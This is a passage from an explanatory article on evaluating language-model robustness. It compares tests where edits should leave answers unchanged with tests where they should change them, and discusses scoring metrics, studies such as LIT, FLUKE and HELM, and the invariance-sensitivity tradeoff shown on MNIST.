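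Thatikonda and colleagues found the same effect in logic problems. They took a translation of each problem into formal logic and changed one operator, for example by replacing "or" with "and" or deleting "not". A solver checked whether the answer to the whole problem had changed. If it hadn't, a language model rewrote the English sentence to match. In a puzzle about the order of books on a shelf, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" might become "the blue book is to the left of the yellow book" without changing the answer.

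On FOLIO, a collection of logic problems written in English, one such edit raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy slightly, from 81.20% to 82.05%, but changed whether the model was correct on 16.18% of the edited problems. These percentages fit a set of 117 problems, 68 of which had a valid edit. On those counts, six answers went from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, raising the number of right answers from 95 to 96.

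Thatikonda and colleagues also calculated accuracy in a way that made it look steadier. For the other 49 problems, which had no valid edit, they reused the model's original answers, which could not change. If the model had lost 20 right answers and gained none, its accuracy on the edited problems would have fallen by 29 points, but the reported accuracy across all the problems would have fallen by only 17.

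An answer that flips after a change such as moving a book from right to left is weaker evidence of over-sensitivity than one that flips after a paraphrase. Moving the book creates a different puzzle that happens to have the same answer, and a model that reasons imperfectly may solve one puzzle and not the other.

When a single edit changed the correct answer, the losses no longer cancelled out. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on FOLIO fell by 23.3 points, whereas it rose by 3.6 points after single edits that preserved the answer. The model gave the old answer to 27.5% of the problems whose answer had changed. That alone doesn't establish over-stability, because FOLIO has three possible answers and guessing would produce the old one about a third of the time. Llama 3 8B gave the old answer 42.0% of the time, which is better evidence because it is above the rate expected from guessing.

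Some studies report the performance drop rate, 1 − A′/A, which is the relative fall in accuracy from A on the original items to A′ on the edited ones. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out two problems with averaging this rate over individual items. The rate is undefined if the model gets the original wrong and some edited version right. It also treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. The average of the two is about −3, which looks like a large improvement even though the changes cancel out.

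They propose Cohen's h instead, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions p and p′:

h = 2·arcsin(√p′) − 2·arcsin(√p).

The measure h gives equal and opposite values for equal and opposite changes. Its average shows the net change, and the average of its absolute value shows how much the scores moved in either direction. For Llama 3 70B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, these averages were −0.04 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that much of the movement cancelled out.

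### Scores that require every answer to be right

An average can also hide which items a model handles reliably. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) points out that a model can average 50% by answering half the questions correctly in every version, or by answering every question correctly in only half the versions. Worst-case accuracy is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

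*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) scores each version of an item 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. It defines worst-case correctness as the lowest score across all versions of the item. The instability score is the highest score minus the lowest, so it is 1 if the model gets the item right in some wordings and wrong in others.

For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues report:

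| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 76.3% |
| Average accuracy across all versions | 73.7% |
| Correct in every version | 58.5% |
| Correct in at least one version | 85.7% |

The last two figures show that wording decided whether the model was right on about 27% of the questions, although the first two suggest that it hardly matters. Those last two figures depend on how many paraphrases the researchers tried. Adding a paraphrase can lower the share of questions the model gets right in every version, but can never raise it.

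Contrast consistency depends on the size of the set in the same way. If a model gets 90% of items right and its errors are independent, it gets all the items in a set of k right with probability 0.9ᵏ:

| Items in the set | Expected consistency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 35% |

Errors are rarely independent. A model with 90% accuracy on sets of four makes 40 errors per 100 sets. Consistency is 60% if each error falls in a different set and 90% if the errors fill ten sets completely.

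The contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues built show why consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, is hard to compare across datasets. Each IMDb set had one original review and one edited version, and the model's consistency was 77.8%, close to the 79% that independent errors would have given. Each BoolQ set had one original question and an average of almost five edited versions. The model got 86.1% of the originals and 71.1% of the edited questions right, so independent errors would have given a consistency of only about 17% if all the sets were the same size. Its actual consistency was 59.0%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in a minority of sets, which the two consistency scores alone don't show.

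Errors cluster similarly in invariance tests. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 24 versions of each item, varying such things as the wording, the worked examples and the temperature. On IMDb reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate. If their errors had been independent, they would have been consistent across all 24 versions on only 33% to 54% of reviews, but they were consistent on 81% to 94%.

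Across six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need to measure robustness separately so often. But on BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by only one point in accuracy, while the first was consistent on 78% of questions and the second on 56%. The tests also used only changes that should leave the answer the same, so they don't measure whether accurate models change their answers when they should.

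### When answers vary by chance

Many models generate their output partly at random, so an answer can change even if the input doesn't. Suppose a model labels a review "positive" with probability p and "negative" otherwise. Two independent runs on the same review disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If p = 0.9, that is 18%, so an edit with no effect would appear to have an 18% flip rate.

One remedy is to make the model always choose its most likely output, as Faghih and colleagues did. This removes most of the randomness from the test, but the model's outputs may still vary randomly when people use it. Another remedy is to run the model several times on each item. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, uses at least five runs. If the model gets item i right in cᵢ of R runs, its accuracy is the average of cᵢ/R over all items.

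Repeated runs also help separate the effect of the edit from chance. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), accuracy fell much more when people reworded the questions than it varied across three runs, so the fall was unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

To measure a flip rate, the tester should also run the unedited item repeatedly and see how often the answer changes. Yang and colleagues did this with ten samples per prompt, using two Llama models, three medical questions and four kinds of edit. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers significantly more than chance did. But in 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was not significantly different from that of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used somewhat different statistics, so part of the difference in results may come from the method. Repeated runs can show only that an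 edit had some effect. Comparing the edit with a paraphrase helps to show whether that effect came from the feature the tester meant to change.

Extra runs should not make the standard stricter by accident. If a model has a 90% chance of getting an item right on each run, requiring five right answers out of five gives it only a 59% chance of passing. A tester who wants to measure sensitivity to wording should average the runs for each version before comparing versions.

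### Three models on the same reviews

An invented example shows how the scores can conflict. A tester has 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative. She writes two variants of each, a full rewrite that keeps the opinion and a lightly edited copy that reverses it. Model A always answers "positive". Models B and C each get 92 of the original reviews right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
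| Originals right | 50 | 92 | 92 |
| Answers kept on rewrites | 100 | 96 | 80 |
| Flip rate on rewrites | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| Reversing edits right | 50 | 30 | 85 |
| Original and reversing edit both right | 0 | 22–30 | 77–85 |

Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish B from C, but B does better on the invariance test and C does much better on the contrast test. Model A beats both on invariance because it answers "positive" for every review. It also gets half of the reversing edits right, because 50 of the reviews changed from negative to positive. But it never gets both reviews in a pair right, since one is always negative.

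The ranges in the last row are there because the totals don't show where the errors fall. B gets 8 originals and 70 reversing edits wrong. If these errors are all in different pairs, they spoil 78 pairs and leave 22. If the 8 wrong originals are in pairs that already have a wrong edit, the errors spoil only 70 pairs and leave 30. C has 8 wrong originals and 15 wrong edits, so it gets between 77 and 85 pairs right. In general, if a model gets a originals and b edits right out of n pairs, the number of fully correct pairs c satisfies

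max(0, a + b − n) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b).

The change in accuracy on the rewrites might not separate B from C either. If all 4 of B's flips turn right answers into wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 88%. If C's 20 flips correct all 8 of its original errors and introduce 12 new ones, its accuracy also falls to 88%. Both would drop four points, although C would have changed its answer five times as often.

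A tester could give credit only when a model answers the original, the rewrite and the reversing edit correctly. Model A would then score 0, model B between 18 and 30, and model C between 57 and 80. Such a score, like the combined score in the FLUKE framework, gives a single ranking but no longer shows which fault a model has.

#### Is the consistency high or low for that accuracy?

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, compare a model's consistency with what one would expect from its accuracy. Suppose a model gets t answers right in n pairs, counting originals and edits together. If every arrangement of those right answers is equally likely, the probability of exactly c fully correct pairs is

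P(c | t) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, t − 2c) · 2^(t − 2c) / C(2n, t),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor chooses the fully correct pairs. The second chooses the pairs with one right answer, and the power of 2 decides which answer in each of those pairs is right. Their relative consistency score is the probability of getting c or fewer fully correct pairs. A low score means that most arrangements with the same accuracy would be more consistent.

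They applied relative consistency to two of Gardner and colleagues' models with nearly equal consistency. The parser got 17.3% of pairs right and the ROPES model 17.6%. But the parser's average accuracy was 55.3%, so arranging its correct answers at random would get about 0.553², or 31%, of pairs right. The ROPES model's average accuracy was 40.1%, which would give about 16%. Relative consistency was close to 0% for the parser and 97.8% for the ROPES model. The parser scored so low because it usually chose the same attachment for both sentences in a pair.

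The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard, which can be misleading. Model B gets 61% of the items in its pairs right, so a random arrangement would make about 37% of the pairs fully correct. But it gets 92% of the originals and 30% of the edits right, so if its errors on the two were independent, about 28% of the pairs (0.92 × 0.30) would be fully correct. Model B would then look unusually inconsistent only because the edited reviews were harder for it than the originals.

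### What a pass or a failure shows

A model can pass an invariance test by ignoring the input, as model A does. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues discuss this problem in their own test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). They gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features. They then added distractions, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history, and measured how similar the new lists were to the old ones.

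The average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with between 0.57 and 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the distractions largely preserved the substance of the answers, although they often changed how many features a model listed. But they note that a model with no moral sensitivity would score as perfectly invariant if it gave generic, template-like answers.

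Their comparison with unrelated cases partly guards against this. It would expose a model that gave the same list for every case, because the model's lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar as its lists for the same case. In effect, the comparison is a simple test in which the answer should change. A model with partly generic answers could still pass, because unrelated cases are much easier to tell apart than two cases that differ in one morally important detail.

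A model may also use so little of the input that most edits cannot affect it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, demonstrated this with a method called input reduction:

1. Estimate how much the model's confidence in its answer would fall if each word were missing.
2. Delete the word that matters least.
3. Repeat for as long as the model keeps its original answer.

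Trying several deletions at each step to find the shortest input that preserved the model's prediction cut SQuAD questions to an average of 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. For example, the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" to the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. People's F1 score fell from 80.6 on the full SQuAD questions to 31.7 on the shortened ones.

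The SQuAD model had to select a phrase from the passage even when the question made no sense, so its high confidence is more worrying than its unchanged answer. The method also searches for words that can be removed without changing the answer, so it doesn't show that the model ignores the same words in every question. But it does show why passing a paraphrase test can be weak evidence that a model understood the question. A model that gives the same answer when the question is reduced to the single word "did" may also give that answer to many paraphrases.

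A model can pass contrast tests with a different shortcut. If every reversing edit adds or removes the word "not", as when "I enjoyed it" becomes "I did not enjoy it", a model that answers "negative" whenever it sees "not", and "positive" otherwise, gets every pair right. An invariance test could catch this by rewriting "I enjoyed every minute" as "I would not have missed a minute". Since the contrast test catches model A, a tester learns more from using both tests. A model using a more elaborate set of shortcuts could still pass both.

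Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning the sets can reveal faults but not rule them out. They say the same of ordinary test sets and other kinds of edit.

If a model passes all of 100 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate on tests of that kind is probably below about 3%, because a model that failed 3% of the time would pass all 100 only about 5% of the time. This limit applies only to the kind of edit tested, so passing 100 typo tests doesn't show how often the model would fail on paraphrases or reversals.

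A single failure can prove more than many passes. If the assumed label is correct and the failure recurs when the tester reruns the model, it shows that the model has a fault on at least that input. To find out how common the fault is, the tester needs a sample of items chosen without regard to whether the model fails on them. To find its cause, she needs to compare the effects of different edits. In the medical questions, for example, paraphrasing changed almost as many answers as swapping the patient's gender did.

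## The same models judged by both kinds of test

Models given both kinds of test usually do much worse on edits that should change the answer than on edits that should not. Some of that difference comes from the models, and the rest arises because the two kinds of edit often also differ in size, difficulty and label quality.

### Rewording a sentence pair and changing its tense

Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used a hand-written grammar of English to edit natural language inference pairs. Their program turns a sentence into a representation of its structure and meaning, alters one feature, such as the tense, and generates every sentence the grammar allows for the result. It keeps the one that GPT-2, an early language model, rates as most probable. An invented pair shows the main edits:

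| Edit | First sentence | Second sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maria is cooking dinner. | Maria is riding a bicycle. | Contradiction |
| Cleft | It is Maria who is cooking dinner. | It is Maria who is riding a bicycle. | Contradiction |
| Passive | Dinner is being cooked by Maria. | A bicycle is being ridden by Maria. | Contradiction |
| Different tenses | Maria will be cooking dinner. | Maria was riding a bicycle. | Neutral |
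| "May" | Maria may be cooking dinner. | Maria is riding a bicycle. | Neutral |

The cleft and the passive preserve the contradiction. The different tenses remove it, because Maria can ride a bicycle today and cook tomorrow. "May" also removes it, because she might not be cooking at all.

Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on unedited pairs from MNLI, an inference dataset that covers many kinds of text. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

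| Edit | Original pairs | Edited pairs | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft in both sentences | 91.9 | 85.2 | 84.0 |
| Passive in both sentences | 95.3 | 91.0 | 90.1 |
| First sentence future, second past | 93.2 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| First sentence past, second future | 91.6 | 42.0 | 34.0 |
| "May" in the first sentence | 90.9 | 15.1 | 8.1 |

(The paper's text and its table of examples disagree about which tense order is which. The rows here follow the examples.)

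The model is fairly robust to clefts and passives, but it fails most of the time on tense and "may". Ignoring tense, "may" and word order could produce most of both results. A model that did so would keep its answer after every edit in the table, so it would score about as well as before on clefts and passives and close to zero on the rest. RoBERTa-large came close to this when the first sentence was in the future tense, but its 42.0% in the other order is too high for a model that ignored tense altogether.

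The training data contained few examples from which the model could learn that these features matter. Among the MNLI sentences that the grammar could parse, 3% were in the future tense and 0.6% contained "may", and Li and colleagues found no pairs with mismatched tenses of this kind. Rarity is not the whole explanation, though. Clefts were even rarer, at 0.2% of the sentences, but a model can ignore a cleft and still get the answer right.

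#### What "consistency" means in these results

The "both right" column is calculated, because the paper reports a score called consistency instead. According to its text, a model is consistent if it gives the original and edited pairs the same label, whether right or wrong, but the reported numbers do not fit that definition.

After further training, RoBERTa-large got 93.7% of the original pairs and 99.1% of the edited pairs right when the first sentence was in the future tense and the second in the past. The edits had changed the correct label to "neutral", so the model could have kept the same answer on at most about 7% of pairs, yet the paper reports a consistency of 92.8%.

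Nor does the score count only pairs on which the model was right both times. On a set of 37 pairs from SNLI, a RoBERTa-large model got no edited pairs right but had a consistency of 5.4%, or two pairs. It had also got exactly two of the originals wrong. The score therefore seems to count pairs on which the model was right both times or wrong both times. If K is the reported consistency, and A and A′ are the accuracies on original and edited pairs, the share with both right is

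(K + A + A′ − 1) / 2.

Under this definition, a low consistency score is bad because it means that the edits turned many right answers into wrong ones. If consistency meant giving the same label before and after an edit, a low score would be desirable when the edit changes the correct label.

#### How much wrong labels could explain

The program assigned new labels by rule, so some were wrong. For example, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", even though the tenses differ. Three experts checked 100 edited pairs and agreed with the assumed label for 92% of label-preserving edits and 76% of label-changing ones. Overall agreement was 79%, which implies that only about a fifth of the pairs had label-preserving edits, so the 92% is a rough estimate.

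If the experts were right, a perfect model would have scored about 92% on the first kind of edit and 76% on the second. Wrong labels would then account for a gap of 16 percentage points, but RoBERTa-large's scores on the two kinds differed by 43 to 86 points.

Label errors could also have lowered each of these scores. In the case most favourable to the model, every answer marked right was on a correctly labelled pair. Its accuracy on those pairs is then its score divided by 0.76, the share of labels that were correct. This gives 7% and 55% for the two tense orders, and 20% for "may". The 76% is an average over all the label-changing edits, and some may have had worse labels. But for the lowest score to rise to 85% in this way, only about 6% of the labels for that edit could have been correct.

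#### What a score of 99% shows

Li and colleagues then added edited pairs to the training data. RoBERTa-large's scores on the three label-changing edits rose to between 99.1% and 99.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at about 90%.

These scores are too high to be evidence of understanding. A model that understood the sentences as the experts did would have agreed with only about 76% of the assumed labels, so one that agrees with 99% has learned the rule that produced them, including its mistakes. That rule could be as simple as answering "neutral" whenever "may" appears or the tenses differ, because all these edits lead to the same label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised such a trick.

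They also tested combinations of edits that were not in the training data. When the tense edits also made both sentences passive, RoBERTa-large scored 94.9% and 98.4%. When the edits turned both sentences into clefts, it scored 76.1% and 87.5%, and the smaller BERT-base scored 46.7% and 76.4%. One possible reason is that a cleft gives both sentences the same main verb, "is", as in "It is Maria who will be cooking dinner." A model that had learned to compare main verbs could then miss the mismatch.

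### Typos and negation across six tasks

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, from BERT to GPT-5, with edits ranging from adding typos to rewriting in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. It used 17 kinds of edit on four classification tasks and 13 on two tasks in which the model writes out its answer. GPT-4o wrote the edited versions, and the researchers discarded those that changed more text than expected, which left about 100 items for each kind of edit in each task.

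For the classification tasks, people first judged whether GPT-4o had made the requested edit and whether the result was fluent. They then did the task on the edited text without knowing the original label. The researchers updated the label if it had changed and rejected items that people found unclear. Negation changed the correct label in 53% of the sentiment items, 49% of the pronoun items and 41% of the dialogue items, so the negated items included both kinds of test.

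For the other two tasks, the researchers checked the items themselves. In one mathematics problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a sports team. The question is how many students are not on the team, and the answer is 17. The edit inserted "not", so that those fractions are not on the team, which changed the answer to 7.

The study's score, U, measures how often an edit changes whether the model is right:

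U = (100 / N) · Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|,

where oᵢ is 1 if the model gets original item i right and 0 if it doesn't, and mᵢ is the same for the edited item. A lower U is better. For these right-or-wrong scores, it equals 100 minus the consistency that Li and colleagues appear to have calculated. The results were:

| Task | Typos, average | Negation, average | Typos, GPT-5 | Negation, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
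| Sentiment of film reviews | 2.1 | 19.1 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Contradictions in dialogue | 4.5 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Finding whom a pronoun refers to | 5.5 | 24.4 | 7.1 | 22.4 |
| School mathematics | 0.8 | 12.8 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Following instructions | 5.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 | 23.0 |
| Finding names in text | 5.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 10.5 |

Negation hurt performance more than typos did in every task, though only slightly more in finding names, where "not" rarely affects the answer. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit had been made did not consistently improve its performance.

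How much the newer models seem to have improved also depends on the test. In the pronoun task, U for turning active sentences into passive ones was 35.8 for BERT and 9.5 for GPT-5. For negation, it was 25.5 and 22.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 100 items. Similarly, in mathematics, Llama 3.1's U for typos fell from 10 with 8 billion parameters to 2 with 405 billion, but its U for negation fell only from 22 to 18.

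A U of 19 could arise because a model sometimes ignores negation, because it sometimes reverses its answer when it should not, or both. If a model got every original review right but always ignored negation, it would fail on the 53% of reviews whose label changed, and its U would be 53. If it instead reversed its answer after every negation, it would fail on the other 47%. Reporting U separately for reviews whose label changed and those whose label did not would distinguish the two faults.

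*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that match captions to pictures, and uses separate scores for the two kinds of test. One score is the average change in how well a caption matches its picture when the caption is paraphrased. Another is how often the original caption matches better than one with the wrong object, colour or number.

Negation scores in the pronoun task were also suspiciously similar. All eight models had a U between 21.4 and 30.6, despite the years of progress between BERT and GPT-5. Negation may have remained equally hard, or some of the new labels may be wrong, in which case even a perfect model would appear to fail. People agreed only moderately on the labels after negation, with a Krippendorff's alpha (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.57 for pronouns and 0.39 for dialogue. If the strongest models all fail on the same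 items, the labels for those items are worth rechecking.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a temperature of 1, which makes their answers vary between runs, while the other prompted models ran at 0. This variation may partly explain why the two reasoning models looked less robust than other large models at finding names.

### One cue behind both results

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, edited the descriptions of 50 programming problems from LeetCode. In one series, they deleted more and more of the text. In another, they swapped decisive words, such as "max" for "min". They then ran the models' programs on the original tests, so a program that passed still solved the original problem.

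GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed about 85% of the time after the heaviest deletions. After the word swaps, they still passed the tests for the original problem 46% of the time, although the new description usually called for a different solution. The function's name explains part of both results. Replacing it with a neutral word lowered the pass rates to about 65% after deletions and 34% after word swaps. A name such as "max_profit" may be enough for a model to recall a familiar solution, which is useful when the description is missing but wrong when the description asks for the minimum.

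The deletions are a doubtful test of invariance. Someone who didn't recognise the problem could not solve it from the few words left, and the best response might be to ask for the rest. The amount deleted is also unclear. The paper reports 90%, but the method it describes, removing 10% of the remaining text ten times, would delete only about 65%.

The word swaps have a different weakness. A program that fails the original tests may not have solved the new problem. Between 8% and 15% of programs failed before any edit, so the 54% that failed after a swap overstates how often the models adapted correctly.

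### Two broad evaluations from 2022 and 2023

HELM, a large benchmark from 2022, used both kinds of test. On 14 of its 16 main datasets, it tested what it calls invariance, using mild edits that preserve the correct label, such as typos and changes of capitalisation. It tested what it calls equivariance, whether answers change when they should, on only two datasets, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and the film reviews of IMDb. Contrast sets existed for only a few datasets, and HELM used ones that Gardner and colleagues had written, keeping only the edits that changed the correct label.

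HELM gave credit for an item only if the model got every version right. On IMDb, the mild edits lowered the score of GLM, a model with 130 billion parameters, by 1.7 points. The contrast sets lowered it from 95.6% to 86.9%. The most extreme falls mostly show that the model could barely do the task. Babbage, an early OpenAI model, fell from 52% to 8.6% on the same dataset, but a model that always gave the same answer would fall from about 50% to zero.

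Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, covered label-changing edits more widely. They describe HELM's robustness tests as small automatic edits that preserve meaning, which overlooks its two contrast sets. Their own study had four parts, two of which used CheckList and contrast sets:

- They trained 19 models to recognise duplicate questions and gave them 53 CheckList tests. Every model scored above 89% on ordinary questions, but none scored above 95% on as many as half of the CheckList tests.
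- They gave contrast sets for nine datasets to Flan-T5, a model with 11 billion parameters. It outscored the models of 2020 on almost all the original items. Its contrast consistency was also much higher on some datasets, including IMDb, but its better accuracy on BoolQ and DROP did not bring a similar gain.

This study is less useful for comparing the two kinds of test on a single model, because it ran the contrast sets mainly on a different model. Its main CheckList score also combines invariance tests, tests in which the answer should change, and simple questions with known answers.

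Gupta and colleagues also checked whether five programs that search for damaging edits had changed the correct labels of the items they edited. GPT-4 judged that three of the programs had done so on about 40% of MNLI items, and a fourth on even more. The 40% is approximate, because GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 80% to 84% of the time on a sample of MNLI items from two of the programs.

### Why the two scores can differ

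If a model scores lower on label-changing edits, it may be ignoring words that matter. But four differences between the tests can also produce a gap:

- **Edit size.** A cleft adds three words to a sentence, while a swap of "max" for "min" changes two letters. Size is a poor guide to meaning. *perturber* measured the two separately and found them almost unrelated, with a typical edit distance of 0.13 for character edits and up to 0.52 for rewrites on a scale from 0 to 1.
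- **Difficulty.** One edit in the instruction-following test changed a limit of fewer than ten words in capitals to a demand for more than ten. A model can find one of these easier than the other without misreading either.
- **Label quality.** New labels are often less reliable than old ones, as the expert check of the tense edits showed.
- **Scoring.** U counts a correction as a failure, while accuracy counts it as a success. A score that requires every version to be right also gets stricter as the tester adds versions.

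*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical advice, controlled for label quality by keeping only the cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the edit. It then recalculated the original score on those cases. When the edit made a patient's language more colourful, a Qwen model's accuracy still fell from 78.5% to 67.1% on one dataset, and a change in the clinicians' majority verdict cannot explain that fall.

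### A matched design

To compare the two kinds of test fairly, a tester can give each source item one edit of each kind and make the two edits as similar as possible. She can do this with small edits and again with large ones. For the source item "The film runs for two hours and I enjoyed every minute", the set might be:

| | Opinion kept | Opinion reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One word | "The film runs for two hours and I loved every minute." | "The film runs for two hours and I hated every minute." |
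| Full rewrite | "I never once looked at my watch. When the credits came up I was sorry to leave." | "I kept looking at my watch. When the credits came up I was glad to leave." |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write all four versions of each source item before running any model. Start with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, so that the reversed versions don't all have the same label.
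2. Measure the length of each version and its edit distance from the source. Revise any set in which the two edits in a row are far apart.
3. Have several people label every version without seeing the source. If they reject one version, drop the whole set, so that all the scores still refer to the same source items. If people make more mistakes on the reversed versions, those versions are probably harder.
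4. Run the source item and each version several times under the same settings.
5. Take the source items that the model usually gets right, and report accuracy separately for each of the four cells.

The same design would have helped with the tense edits. Li and colleagues put one sentence of a pair in the future and the other in the past. A matched control would put both in the future, as in "Maria will be cooking dinner" and "Maria will be riding a bicycle". The two sentences would still contradict each other if people still read them as describing the same moment. A model that ignores tense would pass this control and fail the original test, while one that answers "neutral" whenever it sees "will" would fail the control and pass the original test.

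Because each source item has both edits, the tester can compare failures item by item. For edits of one size, let a be the number of items on which the model fails only the label-preserving edit, b the number on which it fails only the label-changing edit, and n the total. The difference between the two failure rates is (b − a)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(a + b − (b − a)²/n) / n.

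If n is 400, a is 20 and b is 60, the model fails the label-changing edit 10 percentage points more often than the label-preserving one, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points.

Matching the two kinds of edit takes care. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used harmless "placebo" edits as a baseline, but on one dataset they were smaller than the human rewrites they were meant to match. One of its two automatic judges accepted 88% to 97% of the placebo edits as valid and the other only 44% to 72%, which is a reason to have people check the labels. Even versions of equal length can differ in other ways, such as how common their words are, so a tester needs many source items with varied edits.

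Using two sizes of edit also guards against a misleading average. The model that answers "favourable" only when it sees "every minute" would look over-stable on the small edits, where it fails only on "hated". It would look over-sensitive on the large edits, where it fails only on the rewrite that keeps the opinion. If the tester averaged the results for the two sizes, the model would score 50% on each kind of test, and the comparison would show no difference between them.

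## How training against one failure affects the other

Training a model to ignore changes that shouldn't matter can also teach it to ignore changes that should. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why with an argument about image classifiers that applies equally to text.

### Why no radius of stability works

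To make a classifier stable, researchers often choose a distance measure and a radius ε, then train the classifier to give the same answer to every input within ε of a training item. The distance might be the largest change in any pixel's brightness for images, or the number of words that differ for text.

Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of adversarial example within this radius. Both start from an item x that the classifier labels correctly and alter it to x′, where dist(x, x′) ≤ ε:

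- A sensitivity example changes the classifier's answer, so f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An invariance example exposes over-stability: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) is a different valid label.

The first definition leaves out the correct label of x′, because it makes the usual assumption that so small a change can't alter it.

The assumption is safe only if the distance measure agrees with the correct labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned if every input with the same label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label:

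dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

Counting changed words fails this condition. In the review that ends "I enjoyed every minute", changing "enjoyed" to "regretted" reverses the label with a single edit. The full rewrite about never looking at a watch keeps the label but takes 16 single-word insertions, deletions or replacements. Consider what different radii would require for this review:

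- With a radius below 1, training covers only the original wording, so the model may still get the rewrite wrong.
- With a radius of 1, a fully stable model has to call "I regretted every minute" favourable.
- With a radius of 16, training finally covers the rewrite. But it also covers every other text of up to 16 words, and a fully stable model has to call them all favourable.

Suppose a model is trained to give the same answer for every input within distance ε of x. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different correct label, and let x₁ be an input that has the same label as x but lies farther away than ε*. If ε is smaller than ε*, training doesn't cover x₁, and the model may wrongly change its answer there. If ε is at least ε*, the training region includes an input with a different label, and a model that answers x correctly and keeps that answer throughout the region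 gets that input wrong. Choosing a separate ε for each x doesn't help, because any radius large enough to include x₁ also includes the closer input.

### Why a perfect distance measure is out of reach

A better distance measure would reduce the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a fully aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their proof shows how to turn either into the other:

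- **From a distance to a classifier.** Keep one example of each label, such as one favourable and one unfavourable review. Give any new review the label of whichever example is closer. If the new review is favourable, alignment guarantees that the favourable example is closer, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake.
- **From a classifier to a distance.** Set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the perfect classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it doesn't. Inputs with the same label are then always closer than inputs with different labels.

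Researchers therefore can't first find a perfect measure of "small change" and then use it to train the classifier, because such a measure would already solve the task. The result doesn't rule out useful approximations. A robustness test also doesn't need full alignment, which has to hold for all possible reviews and not only for edited versions of the same one.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

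Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They tried to turn each digit into a different one without changing any pixel's brightness by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program found a picture of another digit, lined it up with the original and shifted the brightness of the original's pixels towards it. One of the researchers also edited 50 pictures by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the edited pictures, and an edit counted as a success if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label.

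One of the models they tested came with a mathematical guarantee. For at least 87% of the ordinary test pictures, no change within this radius could move the model away from the original, correct label. On the edited pictures, the results were:

| Edits | People gave a new label | Model agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The 63% (60% in the paper's introduction) looks respectable only because most of the program's edits didn't change the label. The model gave the original label to 96 of those 100 pictures, so it was right about at most four of the 37 whose label had changed. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but the answer it guaranteed was wrong wherever an edit had changed the digit.

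Other models showed the same trade-off at a radius of 0.3. An ordinary model got every picture wrong under attacks meant to preserve the label, while a model trained against such attacks got 92% right. But on the 21 pictures whose label the program had changed, the ordinary model agreed with people on seven and the trained model on none. That is a small sample, but in a series of models trained with different radii, agreement with people fell as the radius grew.

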